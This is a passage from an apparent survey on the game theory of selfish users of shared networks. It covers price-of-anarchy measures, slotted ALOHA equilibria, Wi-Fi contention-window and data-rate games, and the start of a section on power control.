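The price of anarchy and the degradation factor give different values when users differ. In the two-user game in which user 1's payoff is doubled, the price of anarchy rises from 1.13 to 1.5, because the planner now gives everything to user 1, while the degradation factor stays at 1.13. The degradation factor still requires utilities whose numerical values are meaningful, since squaring the payoffs in the ten-user queue would raise it from 3.03 to 9.2. If users' preferences are only rankings, one can say only that a Pareto improvement exists. The selfishness level has the same limitation, as Apt and Schäfer could find no way to define it for games with rankings instead of payoffs.

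### Where zero lies

A ratio also changes when a constant is added to every payoff. With m = 1, the ten users at the queue get 0.083 in total at equilibrium and 0.25 at the optimum. Adding 0.1 to every user's payoff changes nobody's behaviour, but the price of anarchy falls from 3.03 to 1.15. If each user instead pays a fixed fee of 0.01 to stay connected, the total is −0.017 at equilibrium and 0.15 at the optimum, and the ratio is meaningless. *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium in capacity allocation game for self-managed networks* (2012) notes that both prices require payoffs of the same sign.

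The selfishness level does not change when every payoff is shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive number. The difference between optimal and equilibrium welfare, 0.167 here, is also unaffected by a shift, but it changes with the unit of measurement and is hard to compare across games. The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare depends on where zero is set. When the payoff is throughput divided by delay, the usual zero is a natural one, since a user who sends nothing gets nothing. But if users also paid a fixed fee, the ratio would be misleading, because it would change even though the loss would not.

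### Choosing the planner's objective

A planner can maximise something other than the sum. Roughgarden and Tardos also consider the egalitarian objective, which depends only on the worst-off user. Mazumdar and colleagues argue for maximising the product of the users' throughput-to-delay ratios. They derive this objective from fairness conditions that John Nash proposed for bargaining, one of which is that rescaling a user's payoff should not alter the outcome. Maximising the product is also called proportional fairness. It depends on a starting point, the payoffs that users can count on if they do not agree.

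At the queue, maximizing the sum determines only the total throughput, m/2, and not how users share it. Maximizing the product gives each user m/(2N). This equal split also addresses a practical complaint, since Mazumdar and colleagues report that earlier researchers had rejected the network-wide throughput-to-delay ratio as unfair to individual users.

The choice of objective can greatly change the price of anarchy. Gai and colleagues also measure welfare by the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, which peaks where their product does. Because logarithms can be negative, they exponentiate the sums before dividing, and the price of anarchy becomes (N + 1)²/(4N) raised to the power N. For ten users that is about 64,000, although the users, the equilibrium and the waiting times are the same as before. Taking the tenth root gives 3.03, the same as under the egalitarian objective. With identical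 users, the sum, the minimum and the geometric mean of the utilities all give the same ratio, so "about a third of the possible welfare" is a fair description for this queue. The choice of objective matters more when users differ, or when a planner would gain by favouring one of them.

The product also shows what the selfish users leave out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) classes the queue game as an ordinal potential game, which means that a single function rises whenever a user makes a change that benefits itself. Gai and colleagues give a function that, for this queue, reduces to

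(m − X) × x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N.

The users behave as if they were jointly maximising a single expression. The product of their utilities, which the planner maximises, is the same expression except that the idle capacity (m − X) is raised to the power N. Idle capacity keeps delay down, and selfish users count this benefit for only one user, while the planner counts it for all N. A toll that corrects the game has to charge each user for the delay they cause the other N − 1.

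## Random access: transmitting too often on an ALOHA channel

Too much traffic on a shared radio channel destroys packets instead of just delaying them, as it does at a queue. The simplest model of such a channel is slotted ALOHA. Norman Abramson described ALOHA in 1970, and Lawrence Roberts added the slots two years later. All devices keep a common clock, and each slot is just long enough for one packet. A slot succeeds only if exactly one user transmits in it. Phones still rely on the scheme when they first contact a base station. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective for Efficient Modern Random Access* (Hansen, Münster and colleagues, 2024) describes random access in 4G and 5G networks as a simple form of slotted ALOHA on several channels at once.

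In the basic game, N users always have a packet to send. User i transmits in each slot with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and succeeds if no other user transmits. User i's probability of success in a slot is pᵢ times the product of (1 − pⱼ) over the other users.

### One rule for everybody, and free attempts

If a planner has to give every user the same probability p of transmitting in a slot, the slot succeeds with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). The derivative, N(1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np), is zero at p = 1/N, so the best rule produces one attempt per slot on average. The share of successful slots is then (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is 50% for two users and 38.7% for ten, and falls towards 1/e, or 36.8%, as N grows. *Unsourced Random Access* (2025) gets the same limit from a model with infinitely many users, who together make λ attempts per slot on average. The success rate in that model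 is λe^(−λ), which peaks at 1/e when λ = 1.

If transmitting carries no penalty, a selfish user has no reason to limit their transmission probability to 1/N. An attempt succeeds if the others are silent, and the user loses nothing if they are not. Always transmitting is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any other choice and is sometimes better. If two users both always transmit, neither gets any packets through, but neither would gain by being the only one to stop.

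### A cost for each attempt

Suppose, as in the earlier single-slot game between two devices, that a delivered packet is worth 1 and each attempt costs c in energy, with c between 0 and 1. User i's utility is

uᵢ = pᵢ × [product of (1 − pⱼ) over the other users − c].

The bracket is the average gain from one attempt. If it is positive, the user's best response is to transmit in every slot, and if it is negative, to stay silent. A user is willing to choose at random only if the bracket is exactly zero. When all users transmit with the same probability, this requires (1 − p)^(N−1) = c, so the symmetric equilibrium is

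p = 1 − c^(1/(N−1)).

Each attempt then succeeds with probability c, so the users' Np attempts per slot deliver Npc packets on average. The energy used reduces their total payoff by the same amount, so each user's net payoff is zero, as it was for two devices.

For ten users and c = 0.1, the equilibrium p is 1 − 0.1^(1/9), or about 0.226. A planner who also counts the energy maximises Np[(1 − p)^(N−1) − c], which peaks when (1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np) = c. This gives p ≈ 0.080, slightly below 1/N because each attempt uses energy.

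| Ten users, c = 0.1 | Attempts per slot | Idle slots | Successful slots | Collisions | Total net payoff per slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 2.26 | 7.7% | 22.6% | 69.7% | 0 |
| Planner, same p for all | 0.80 | 43.2% | 37.8% | 19.0% | 0.30 |
| One user at a time | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |

The over-use ratio against the planner who treats everyone alike is 2.8. The price of anarchy is infinite because the users' net payoff at the equilibrium is zero. The loss in throughput is much smaller, with the share of slots that deliver a packet falling from 37.8% to 22.6%.

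Lowering the transmission cost c does not help these users. If a better radio halved c to 0.05, each would transmit with probability 0.283, throughput would fall to 14%, and the net payoff would still be zero. Raising c would increase throughput until c reached 0.387, where the ten users would choose p = 0.1 on their own. Charging a fee for each attempt relies on this effect.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* gives a single function that tracks every user's incentives in this game. The function is the probability that a slot is not idle, minus the users' total costs. It counts a collision as much as a success because a user who joins a busy slot bears only the cost of its own attempt, not the loss of the other user's packet.

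### One user holds the channel

As with two devices, there are also equilibria in which one user transmits in every slot and the others stay silent. That user gets 1 − c, or 0.9. No set of transmission probabilities gives a higher total. The total is linear in each user's probability when the others are fixed, so some arrangement in which each user either always transmits or never does is at least as good as any random one, and the best of these has a single sender. If these equilibria are included, the price of stability is 1, although nine of the ten users get nothing.

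Many equilibria lie in between. Any group of k users, with k at least 2, can transmit with probability 1 − c^(1/(k−1)) each while the rest stay silent. A silent user would face more competition than the group's members do, so it has no reason to join. Ten users therefore have 1,023 equilibria, one for each non-empty group, and only the ten with a single sender give any user a positive net payoff.

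*Impact of Transmission Cost on Age of Information at Nash Equilibrium* (Badia, 2021) excludes the single-sender equilibria as unfair and counts only the symmetric one, so its price of stability is infinite too. Its formula for the symmetric equilibrium, 1 − c, is right only for two users. But the symmetric equilibrium is as unstable with ten users as with two, so it may not last. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* compares the two-user game to chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

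The size of the loss therefore depends on what the planner is allowed to do. A planner who can only assign one common probability gets 0.30 per slot. A planner who can choose a single sender gets 0.90. Making the users take turns also yields 0.90, with 0.09 for each user. Users of plain ALOHA have no way to agree on turns, but *Self-Adaptive Threshold ALOHA* (2026) describes a rule that produces them using one bit of feedback about the channel per slot. Each device adjusts its transmission probability in response, and after a finite time the devices settle into a rotation without collisions, provided that a threshold in the rule is at least as large as the number of devices. The rule assumes that every device follows it. Still, it means that the 1/e ceiling applies only to users who ignore what has happened on the channel.

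### Packets that arrive and leave

According to *Random Access Game in Fading Channels with Capture* (2010), MacKenzie and Wicker were the first to study slotted ALOHA from the user's side. In their 2003 paper, *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information*, a user joins the game when it has a packet to send and leaves once the packet gets through. All users know how many are competing. Each attempt has a cost c, and users value a later success less than an immediate one.

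When the number of competitors n is large, each transmits with probability about (−ln c)/n at equilibrium, so the channel sees about −ln c attempts per slot regardless of n. A fraction −c ln c of slots carries a successful transmission. The system is stable if new packets arrive at a lower rate than this, and the backlog grows without bound if they arrive at a higher rate. The table compares this equilibrium with the choice of a planner who gives everyone the same transmission probability and takes the energy cost into account.

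| Cost per attempt | Attempts per slot, selfish | Attempts per slot, planner | Successful slots, selfish | Successful slots, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.97 | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.78 | 23.0% | 35.8% |
| 1/e ≈ 0.368 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 36.8% | 28.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 34.7% | 23.0% |

At c = 1/e the selfish channel is stable for every arrival rate below 1/e, the same range as ALOHA under central control. MacKenzie and Wicker take this as a sign that selfish users need not harm the system. That is true of throughput, but the energy users spend cancels the entire value of their packets, while a planner who sent fewer packets would leave them a net 0.12 per slot. Selfish users still over-use the channel at high costs, making more than twice as many attempts as the planner would want in every row.

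The model also covers receivers that can sometimes pick out the strongest of several packets, an ability engineers call capture. In MacKenzie and Wicker's version, senders are scattered at random around the receiver, and whenever two or more transmit, the strongest packet gets through with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half and there is no penalty for transmitting, everyone transmits all the time, but half the slots still succeed, compared with 57% under the best central control. With q separate channels and users who pick one at random, the stable range is q times as large.

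MacKenzie and Wicker warn that users who know less do not necessarily do worse, since in some games ignorance helps the players. Altman, El Azouzi and Jiménez (2004), in *Slotted Aloha as a game with partial information*, drop the assumption that each mobile can see how many others have packets waiting. El-Azouzi, Sabir and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling Slotted Aloha as a Stochastic Game with Random Discrete Power Selection*, describe the model in detail. A mobile holds one packet at a time. A new packet arrives with a fixed probability per slot and is sent immediately. After a collision, the mobile retransmits in each slot with a probability it chooses. If two mobiles both choose to retransmit in every slot, then once they collide they will collide in every later slot.

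According to El-Azouzi and colleagues, several earlier studies found that selfish use probably leads to network collapse. They propose letting mobiles pick at random among several power levels, so that one packet is often stronger than the rest. This helps selfish mobiles, though less than it helps mobiles that share a common goal. Simeone and Bar-Ness studied two transmitters that set their transmission probabilities according to their queues, and found that random packet arrivals also make selfish access more efficient, since a user with an empty queue has nothing to send.

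### Users who remember the last attempt

In plain slotted ALOHA, each user transmits with the same probability in every slot. Ma, Misra and Rubenstein (2009), in *An Analysis of Generalized Slotted-Aloha Protocols*, give each user two probabilities, one for the slot after a success and one for the slot after a collision. Cooperative users do best if they always transmit after a success and almost never after a collision. A user who transmits successfully then keeps the channel until another user transmits.

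To estimate the throughput, let ε be the small probability that a user transmits after a collision. A sender holding the channel loses it when one of the other N − 1 users transmits, which happens at a rate of about (N − 1)ε per slot. When nobody holds the channel, one of the N users captures it at a rate of about Nε. The channel is therefore in successful use for a fraction N/(2N − 1) of the time, which is 2/3 for two users and stays above 1/2 for any number. This is higher than 1/e, but a user can wait a very long time for its turn. Ma and colleagues find that limiting the average run to eight slots still leaves throughput close to one half.

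Without a cost, a selfish user sets both probabilities to 1, and when several do so the total throughput is zero. To model battery limits, Ma and colleagues cap the fraction of slots in which a user may transmit. They study two users, first with one moving before the other:

- Up to a cap of 1/3, both users spend their whole allowance, and a larger allowance gives both more throughput. Near 1/3 they behave much as cooperative users would, and together get close to 2/3.
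- Between 1/3 and 2/3, they still spend everything, but a larger allowance now gives both of them less.
- Above 2/3, the first mover turns aggressive and takes most of the throughput, and the other holds back.

When the users instead choose simultaneously with a cap of 0.5, they face a prisoner's dilemma between a cooperative and a greedy setting. With a high cap, they choose between a mild and an aggressive setting, and the game becomes chicken. Two mild users get 0.25 each, and two aggressive users get nothing. If only one is aggressive, it gets 0.36 and the other gets 0.12. A larger battery can therefore make both users worse off, just as the cheaper radio reduced both users' throughput in the basic game.

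### Users who want a fixed rate

A voice call or a sensor may need a certain rate and have no use for more throughput. Menache and Shimkin (2007), in *Fixed-Rate Equilibrium in Wireless Collision Channels*, give each user i a required rate ρᵢ, and each user transmits just often enough to get it. At an equilibrium, pᵢ times the product of (1 − pⱼ) over the other users j equals ρᵢ for every user i.

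Apart from borderline cases, this game has either two equilibria or none. Suppose two users each need 0.09 packets per slot. At equilibrium, both transmit with the same probability p, where p(1 − p) = 0.09, so p is either 0.1 or 0.9. The users get the same throughput in both cases, but they use nine times as much energy in the second. If each needs only 0.01 packets per slot, the solutions are about 0.01 and 0.99, and the energy ratio is about 98. This ratio grows without limit as the required rate shrinks, so the price of anarchy, measured in total power, is unbounded.

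The better equilibrium is also the social optimum, because a planner who has to meet the same demands faces the same equations and can only choose between the same two solutions. The price of stability is therefore 1. Over-use disappears here because the users' demands are limited, like those of a phone that needs only a certain SINR.

An equilibrium exists for n users whenever their demands add up to at most (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), and therefore for any number of users if the demands add up to at most 1/e. *Random Access Game in Fading Channels with Capture* reports a related result, that selfish ALOHA users can satisfy any set of rate demands that a centrally controlled system could.

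Menache and Shimkin (2008), in *Efficient Rate-Constrained Nash Equilibrium in Collision Channels with State Information*, prove that users converge to the good equilibrium if they start with a transmission probability of zero and repeatedly adjust it to the channel they observe. In the example with demands of 0.09, both users move to 0.09, then 0.0989, then 0.0999, approaching 0.1. Users who start at 0.85 also converge to 0.1. But if both start at 0.95, each finds the channel free only 5% of the time and cannot meet its demand even by transmitting in every slot.

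The proof assumes a fixed set of users who estimate the channel perfectly. Menache and Shimkin concede that fluctuations in a real system could push it to the bad equilibrium, and that a central manager may still have to intervene. They also show that the main results still hold when signal quality varies over time and each user transmits only when its signal is good.

### Keeping information fresh

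For a temperature sensor, the age of the last delivered reading, called the age of information, matters more than the number of packets delivered. In Badia's model, age is the number of slots since the user's last success. A user that succeeds in each slot with probability s has an average age of 1/s − 1, and it minimises this age plus c times its transmission probability. Because c is now measured against slots of delay, it can be much larger than 1.

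These users transmit more when the channel is crowded, because a sensor's age grows without limit if it goes silent. Users who want throughput instead give up when the channel is too busy for an attempt to be worthwhile. With two users, the best response to a neighbour who transmits with probability p is to transmit with probability 1/√(c(1 − p)), capped at 1, which rises with p. With c = 5, two users who both start at 0.5 move to 0.63, 0.74, 0.87 and then 1, where no update gets through.

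Higher costs stop this escalation. A better equilibrium for N users must satisfy p²(1 − p)^(N−1) = 1/c, which has a solution only if the cost c is at least 6.75 for two users and about 184 for ten. With two users and c = 10, each transmits with probability 0.41, while a planner would choose 0.29. The equilibrium lowers the average age of information from the planner's 3.9 slots to 3.1, but once energy is counted, the users are 7% worse off than under the planner. Everybody always transmitting is still an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is infinite at any cost. The equation's other solution, 0.87 here, is also an equilibrium, although an unstable one, because each user's utility has a single peak in its own probability. Badia dismisses this solution as a minimum of the utility.

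*Strategic Backoff of Slotted ALOHA for Minimal Age of Information* (Buratto, Munari and Badia, 2025) adds waiting times and finds a similar pattern. It compares nodes that pause after every attempt with nodes that pause only after a collision. At low cost, the only equilibrium is for every node to transmit whenever it can. At higher costs, both rules have an equilibrium that approaches the planner's result, and it does so faster when nodes pause only after collisions. Nodes that pause after every attempt exceed the planner's transmission rate by more but keep the average age lower.

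*Static and Repeated Cooperative Games for the Optimization of the AoI* (2025) considers two sensors that also have an incentive to save transmission tokens. Losses above 20% occur only when the transmission cost is low and that incentive has a large weight. When the cost and the incentive are both high relative to age, the sensors spread their transmissions over time and avoid collisions.

### Sending several copies

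Newer random access schemes let a user send several copies of a packet within a frame, a fixed group of slots. When one copy arrives alone, the receiver decodes it and subtracts the other copies from the slots where they collided, which can let it decode other users' packets. Each user chooses how many copies to send, and every extra copy helps its sender but interferes with everyone else's packets.

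In Hansen and colleagues' model, each copy a user sends subtracts 1 from its payoff and each packet that gets through adds r, so 1/r plays the part of c. They simulate 90 users in frames of 100 slots. The users take turns switching to the number of copies that gives them the highest payoff, until none can gain by changing. *Statistical Verification of Medium-Access Parameterization for Power-Grid Edge Ad Hoc Sensor Networks* (2026) also relies on simulation to study the access settings of sensors on a power grid. It accepts a setting as an approximate equilibrium if no node could raise its chance of meeting its requirements by more than a chosen factor.

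In Hansen and colleagues' simulation, users send one copy each when the reward is 4 or less. At a reward of 4.5, throughput is 17% higher than with single copies. At 8, half of the users send two copies and half send three, and the gain falls to 10%. From 9 upwards, throughput declines as users crowd the frame with copies, which Hansen and colleagues call a tragedy of the commons. Small frames are even more sensitive. With four users, five slots and a reward of 500, throughput is 0.55 packets per slot at an equilibrium where users mix one, two and three copies, compared with 0.41 for single copies. At another equilibrium, where they also sometimes send four copies, it is only 0.30.

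## Wi-Fi: short waiting times and slow data rates

Unlike an ALOHA user, a Wi-Fi station (a device on a Wi-Fi channel) listens before it transmits. *DOMINO* (Raya, Hubaux and Aad, 2004) describes the procedure. A station with a packet to send waits until the channel has been silent for a short fixed time, and then for a random number of time slots. In 802.11b, an early version of the standard, a slot lasts 20 microseconds and the station picks a number from 0 to 31 with equal odds. The station counts down while the channel is silent, pauses while another station transmits, and sends when it reaches zero.

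The receiver confirms each packet with a short acknowledgement. If none arrives, the sender assumes a collision, doubles the range of possible waits (the contention window) and tries again. After a success, it goes back to the shortest window. Below, a window of W means a wait between 0 and W − 1 slots, so the standard's shortest window is 32.

Because Wi-Fi stations listen before transmitting, an empty slot wastes only 20 microseconds, whereas a collision lasts as long as a whole packet, often more than a millisecond. A planner would therefore want far fewer transmission attempts than the average of one per slot, across all stations, that suits ALOHA.

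### A station that shortens its own wait

In the game that Čagalj and colleagues analyse, each cheating station picks a window and keeps it, even after a collision. It waits (W − 1)/2 slots on average and then transmits, so it transmits in a fraction τ = 2/(W + 1) of the slots. (A period when another station is transmitting counts as one slot, however long it lasts.) Its throughput has the form

r = aτ/(bτ + c),

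where a, b and c depend only on the other stations. The top of the fraction is the data that the station delivers in an average slot, and the bottom is the length of that slot. The slope of r in τ is ac/(bτ + c)², which is positive unless another station transmits in every slot. A station therefore always gains by shortening its window, whatever window the others use, as long as none of them is at 1.

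The table shows the percentage of time that each of two cheaters spends sending successful packets, according to the model, when every packet lasts 50 slots.

| Window of station 1 | Window of station 2 | Station 1 | Station 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 42% | 42% |
| 8 | 32 | 74% | 17% |
| 8 | 8 | 42% | 42% |
| 4 | 8 | 57% | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 4 | 60% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

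The first round of this race barely changes the two stations' throughput, because the time they lose to extra collisions is about the time they save by waiting less. The large loss comes at the end, when both transmit in every slot. With more stations, throughput falls much sooner. Ten cheating stations spend 73% of the time on successful packets with a window of 32, but only 25% with a window of 8. Their best common window is about 100, which gives 84%.

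### Does the network collapse?

Čagalj and colleagues prove that at every Nash equilibrium at least one cheater has a window of 1, which means transmitting in every slot. The converse is also true, as it is for users who choose transmission probabilities and pay nothing for their attempts. If there are C cheaters and the longest window is W, there are W^C possible combinations of windows, and (W − 1)^C of them have nobody at 1. The number of equilibria is therefore

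W^C − (W − 1)^C.

In one family of equilibria, a single station uses a window of 1 and gets the entire channel. In the other, two or more stations use a window of 1 and no station gets any throughput. Total throughput is highest when one station holds the channel, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is infinite, as on an ALOHA channel without transmission costs.

Čagalj and colleagues call the second family, a collapse of the network, the most likely outcome. They do not derive this, but argue that each cheater strives for as much of the channel as it can get, so more than one will end up at window 1. Collapses are a small share of the equilibria. With two cheaters and a longest window of 1,024, only one of the 2,047 equilibria is a collapse, and with ten cheaters, 99.6% of the equilibria give everything to one station. These counts are a poor guide to what happens, though,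 since most of the equilibria differ only in the windows of stations that get nothing anyway.

A better argument for collapse is that a window of 1 is weakly dominant, like constant transmission on an ALOHA channel with free attempts. If all the cheaters respond at once to a channel where everyone waits, they all move to a window of 1 and are stuck there. If they move one at a time, the first takes the channel and the rest lose nothing by keeping their current windows, so the outcome depends on what stations do when they are indifferent.

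The prediction of collapse assumes that stations don't care how much energy they use to transmit. If they care even slightly, a station in a collapsed network would gain by switching to the longest window, so collapse is no longer an equilibrium and the game becomes chicken, as it does on an ALOHA channel. In *Selfishness, Not Always A Nightmare*, Chen and Leneutre account for energy use, let stations care about the future, and find that the stations can settle on a common window that is best for all of them. The equilibria where one station takes everything remain when energy use is included, so unfairness is a more robust prediction than collapse.

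Čagalj and colleagues also simulated 20 stations within range of each other on a busy 2 Mbit/s channel. When one station cheated, its throughput kept rising as its window shrank, at the expense of the 19 stations that followed the standard, and the results matched the model well. When ten stations cheated using the same window, their throughput peaked at a window of about 30. With seven cheaters, the peak was at 20.

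These windows are efficient for the cheaters but not for the channel as a whole. If the cheaters waited longer, there would be fewer collisions, but the stations that follow the standard would also get more time on the channel. In the same model, ten stations alone on the channel, sending packets of this length, would do best with a window of about 200. Even when the cheaters used a window of 30, close to the standard's starting window, each cheater got about 11,500 bytes per second and each standard station about 2,300, because only the standard stations doubled their windows after each collision.

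### Short windows in real devices

Raya and colleagues showed that this kind of cheating takes little work. They had two laptops send data to a third, all with the same kind of Wi-Fi card, and used an open-source driver to overwrite the window stored on one sender's card. The shorter they made the window, the more throughput that laptop got and the less the other sender got.

Tan and Guttag doubted that manufacturers would do the same, because a card that broke the standard might fail certification and hurt the maker's reputation. But in *Experimental assessment of the backoff behavior of commercial IEEE 802.11b network cards*, Bianchi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2007) measured the waits of six cards from well-known vendors with a purpose-built device and found that none behaved as the standard prescribes.

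Cards with Ralink and Realtek chips drew their waits from 0 to 7 slots instead of the standard 0 to 31, and a Broadcom card under Linux drew from 0 to 15. When the Ralink card competed with an Atheros card that used the standard range, it got about four times the throughput. The formula for τ predicts a ratio of 4.4.

Short windows do not always give a card an advantage in practice. The Realtek card shared the channel evenly with the Atheros card, and Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the Realtek card switches between two window settings. Other cards waited too long when they were alone on the channel, because the laptop's software did not supply the next packet in time. Bianchi and colleagues attribute some of the odd behaviour to poor design or drivers, and their measurements cannot show whether any maker chose a short window to outperform its rivals. The tests also kept every card constantly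 busy, which ordinary use rarely does, and the cards are now almost twenty years old.

A station can also take time from others by overstating how long an exchange will last. Each packet includes this duration, and other stations are supposed to stay silent until it has passed. Raya and colleagues list overstating it among the possible ways to cheat. In the same experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, four of the six cards lost between 61% and 83% of their throughput when the test device overstated the duration. The other two lost little because they broke the rule and ignored it.

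*BLADE* (2026) traces stalls in cloud gaming to long gaps in which a Wi-Fi sender cannot deliver packets. It has all transmitters adjust their windows together in response to a signal that each can observe. In tests with commercial access points and in simulations, this cut the longest packet delays more than fivefold under heavy contention and reduced video stalls by over 90%. The gains depend on every station following the rule, but in the window game, a station that kept a short window while the others lengthened theirs would get more than its share.

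### Slow packets that hold the channel

A station can also take too much channel time without changing its contention window. Wi-Fi offers several data rates, and fewer packets are lost to noise at slower rates. But each packet then takes longer to send. The standard gives competing stations roughly equal numbers of chances to transmit, regardless of how long each transmission lasts.

A slow station can greatly reduce a fast station's throughput even when neither is selfish. Suppose one station can send at 11 Mbit/s and another, far from its receiver, only at 1 Mbit/s. They take turns sending packets of the same size. Ignoring overheads, each gets 0.92 Mbit/s, so the fast station gets less than the slow one would get alone. If each sent for half the time instead, they would get 5.5 and 0.5 Mbit/s.

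Tan and Guttag, whose analysis dates from 2005 although it was posted online only in 2026, ask what rate a selfish station would pick. In their example there are two stations and two rates, and a packet at the slow rate takes twice as long. Without losses, a station alone on the channel would get 3.2 Mbit/s at the fast rate and 1.6 at the slow one. Station 2 has a perfect link. Station 1 gets 60% of its packets through at the fast rate and 95% at the slow rate. Alone, it would choose the fast rate, which gives it 1.92 Mbit/s instead of 1.52. In competition, the throughputs in Mbit/s are as follows, with station 1's first:

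| | Station 2: fast | Station 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Station 1: fast** | 0.96, 1.60 | 0.64, 1.07 |
| **Station 1: slow** | 1.01, 1.07 | 0.76, 0.80 |

Station 1 does better with the slow rate whatever station 2 does. When station 2 is fast, the slow rate raises station 1's share of channel time from half to two thirds. Station 2 always does better with the fast rate. At the only equilibrium, where station 1 is slow and station 2 is fast, station 1 gets 0.05 Mbit/s more than if both were fast, station 2 gets 0.53 Mbit/s less, and the total is 19% lower.

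No other cell in the table is better for both stations, so the loss here is in total throughput. But both could gain if they could divide the time differently. With 55% of the time at the fast rate, station 1 would get 1.06 Mbit/s and station 2 would get 1.44 Mbit/s.

If station 2 had the same poor link as station 1, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each station would choose the slow rate and get 0.76 Mbit/s, although each would get 0.96 Mbit/s if both chose the fast rate. The price of anarchy would be 1.26.

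The more stations share a channel, the more incentive each has to lower its data rate. A station alone on the channel gains from halving its data rate only if its success rate more than doubles. When n stations take turns and the others use the fast rate, one station's slow packet lengthens the round from n to n + 1 packet times, and that station bears only its share of the delay. It then gains from halving its data rate if its success rate rises by a factor of more than (n + 1)/n, which is 1.5 for two stations and 1.1 for ten.

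The same reasoning applies to packet size. A longer packet is more likely to contain an error, so a station alone on a noisy channel would keep its packets fairly short. When stations compete, the others bear part of the time lost to a failed long packet, so the sender's best packet size is larger.

Tan and Guttag tested the rate game in a simulation of two connections, with signal quality that varied and the usual Internet traffic rules. One sender was 130 metres from its receiver and would have sent at 5.5 Mbit/s if alone. The other was 10 metres from its receiver. When the distant sender used a fixed 2 Mbit/s instead, its throughput rose by 11%, the near sender's fell by 53%, and the total fell by 34%.

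### Fixed shares of airtime

A station's throughput is its share of the channel time multiplied by the data it delivers per unit of that time. If the share does not depend on the station's choices, it can gain only by delivering more per unit of time, so its best rate in competition is the same as its best rate alone. In the example, if station 1 were guaranteed half of the time, it would get 0.96 Mbit/s at the fast rate and 0.76 Mbit/s at the slow rate.

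Tan and Guttag point out that any fixed division of airtime, equal or not, would remove the incentive, so who deserves more airtime is a separate question. Equal airtime is a natural default, but it hurts stations with poor links. For example, the throughput of the 1 Mbit/s station above would fall from 0.92 to 0.5 Mbit/s.

Details of the protocol can bring back the incentive to use a slow rate. Tan and Guttag examined 802.11e, then a draft extension of the standard, which lets a station that wins the channel send several packets within a time limit. If the station has to stop at the first lost packet, a slower rate with fewer losses lets it hold the channel longer. In a version of the example with this rule, station 1 again chooses the slow rate, and total throughput is 14% lower than if both stations had used the fast one. If the station may use its whole time even after losing packets,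 every equilibrium is efficient in the sense that each station uses its best rate. But errors tend to come in bursts, so a station that keeps sending after a loss often wastes the rest of its time.

Tan and Guttag therefore proposed adjusting the contention windows to guarantee each station a share of the time over a longer period. In their simulation, they gave the distant sender waits of 0 to 26 slots and the near one 0 to 36, instead of 0 to 31 for both. The distant sender then did better at its efficient rate than it had by slowing down under the standard, and total throughput was more than 30% higher. But fixed windows do not guarantee a share of time, because a station could still slow down and hold the channel longer. The windows would have to change whenever the stations' use of time changed, and Tan and Guttag had not yet built a protocol that did this.

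According to *Joint Rate Adaptation and Medium Access in Wireless LANs* (Chen and Vasilakos, 2012), equal airtime improved performance in experiments reported in *Time-based Fairness Improves Performance in Multi-rate WLANs* (Tan and Guttag, 2026; first published in 2004). In Chen and Vasilakos's model, each station chooses both a window and a data rate. A station lengthens its own packets to match when another takes longer to send one. Once all packets last equally long, each station's throughput depends on its rate R only through R(1 − e(R)), where e(R) is the fraction of packets lost to errors. A station alone on the channel would maximise the same expression.

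### Everyone slows down

*Rate Adaptation Games in Wireless LANs* (Chaporkar, Proutiere and Radunović, 2008), a Microsoft Research study, analyzes stations that have equally good links and use the standard contention windows. Each station chooses its data rate based on how many times in a row its packet has failed. At the equilibrium, the stations lose up to 50% of the throughput they could have, a price of anarchy of 2. The loss is significant once there are more than two stations.

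Ten cooperating stations with a fairly strong signal would start at 36 Mbit/s and speed up to 54 Mbit/s after repeated failures. If the stations are selfish, they start at 24 Mbit/s and slow down to 18. After several failures, a selfish station faces a long wait if it fails again, so it chooses a safer rate. It ignores the time that its slow packets take from the others, including time lost in collisions. Wi-Fi has an option to send a short reservation message before each packet, which makes collisions shorter, but this does not solve the problem. With four to eight stations, it sometimes creates a loss where there was none.

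Chaporkar and colleagues propose that a station should return to its shortest window after a packet fails because of noise, and lengthen its window only after a collision. Failures due to noise then no longer cause long waits, so stations have less reason to choose slow data rates. This removes the loss in many cases with fewer than six stations and reduces it when there are more. The station must be able to tell noise from collisions, but the standard provides no way to do this.

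Slow rates can also arise without selfishness. Chaporkar and colleagues report that most commercial devices in 2008 used a simple rule that lowers the data rate when packets fail. On a crowded channel, such a device can mistake collisions for noise and slow down, so its packets take longer to send and the channel becomes more crowded. A slow station in a busy café may be following this kind of rule, so its slow rate alone does not show that anybody chose it for gain.

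## Power control: when every transmitter raises its voice level or saves its battery

Phones in one cell can transmit at the same time in the same band if each spreads its signal over a much wider band than its data need, using a code of its own. The IS-95 phone standard worked this way. When the base station listens for one phone's code, that phone's signal gains an advantage of a factor G, the spreading gain, over everything else. Let qᵢ be the power with which phone i's signal arrives, in multiples of the noise power. Its SINR is then

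gᵢ = G qᵢ / (1 + sum of the other phones' q).

If K phones all arrive with the same power q and SINR g, solving for q gives

q = g / (G − (K − 1)g).

The power they need therefore grows without limit as (K − 1)g approaches G. Radios that do not spread their signals have G = 1.

### Calls that need a fixed SINR

Phones on voice calls each use the lowest power that reaches a fixed SINR target. Suppose G = 64 and five phones each need an SINR of 6. A phone alone in the cell needs a received power of 6/64, or 0.094. When all five transmit at 0.094, interference raises the power each needs to 0.129. As the phones keep adjusting, their received power rises to 0.142, then 0.147, and approaches 6/(64 − 24) = 0.15.

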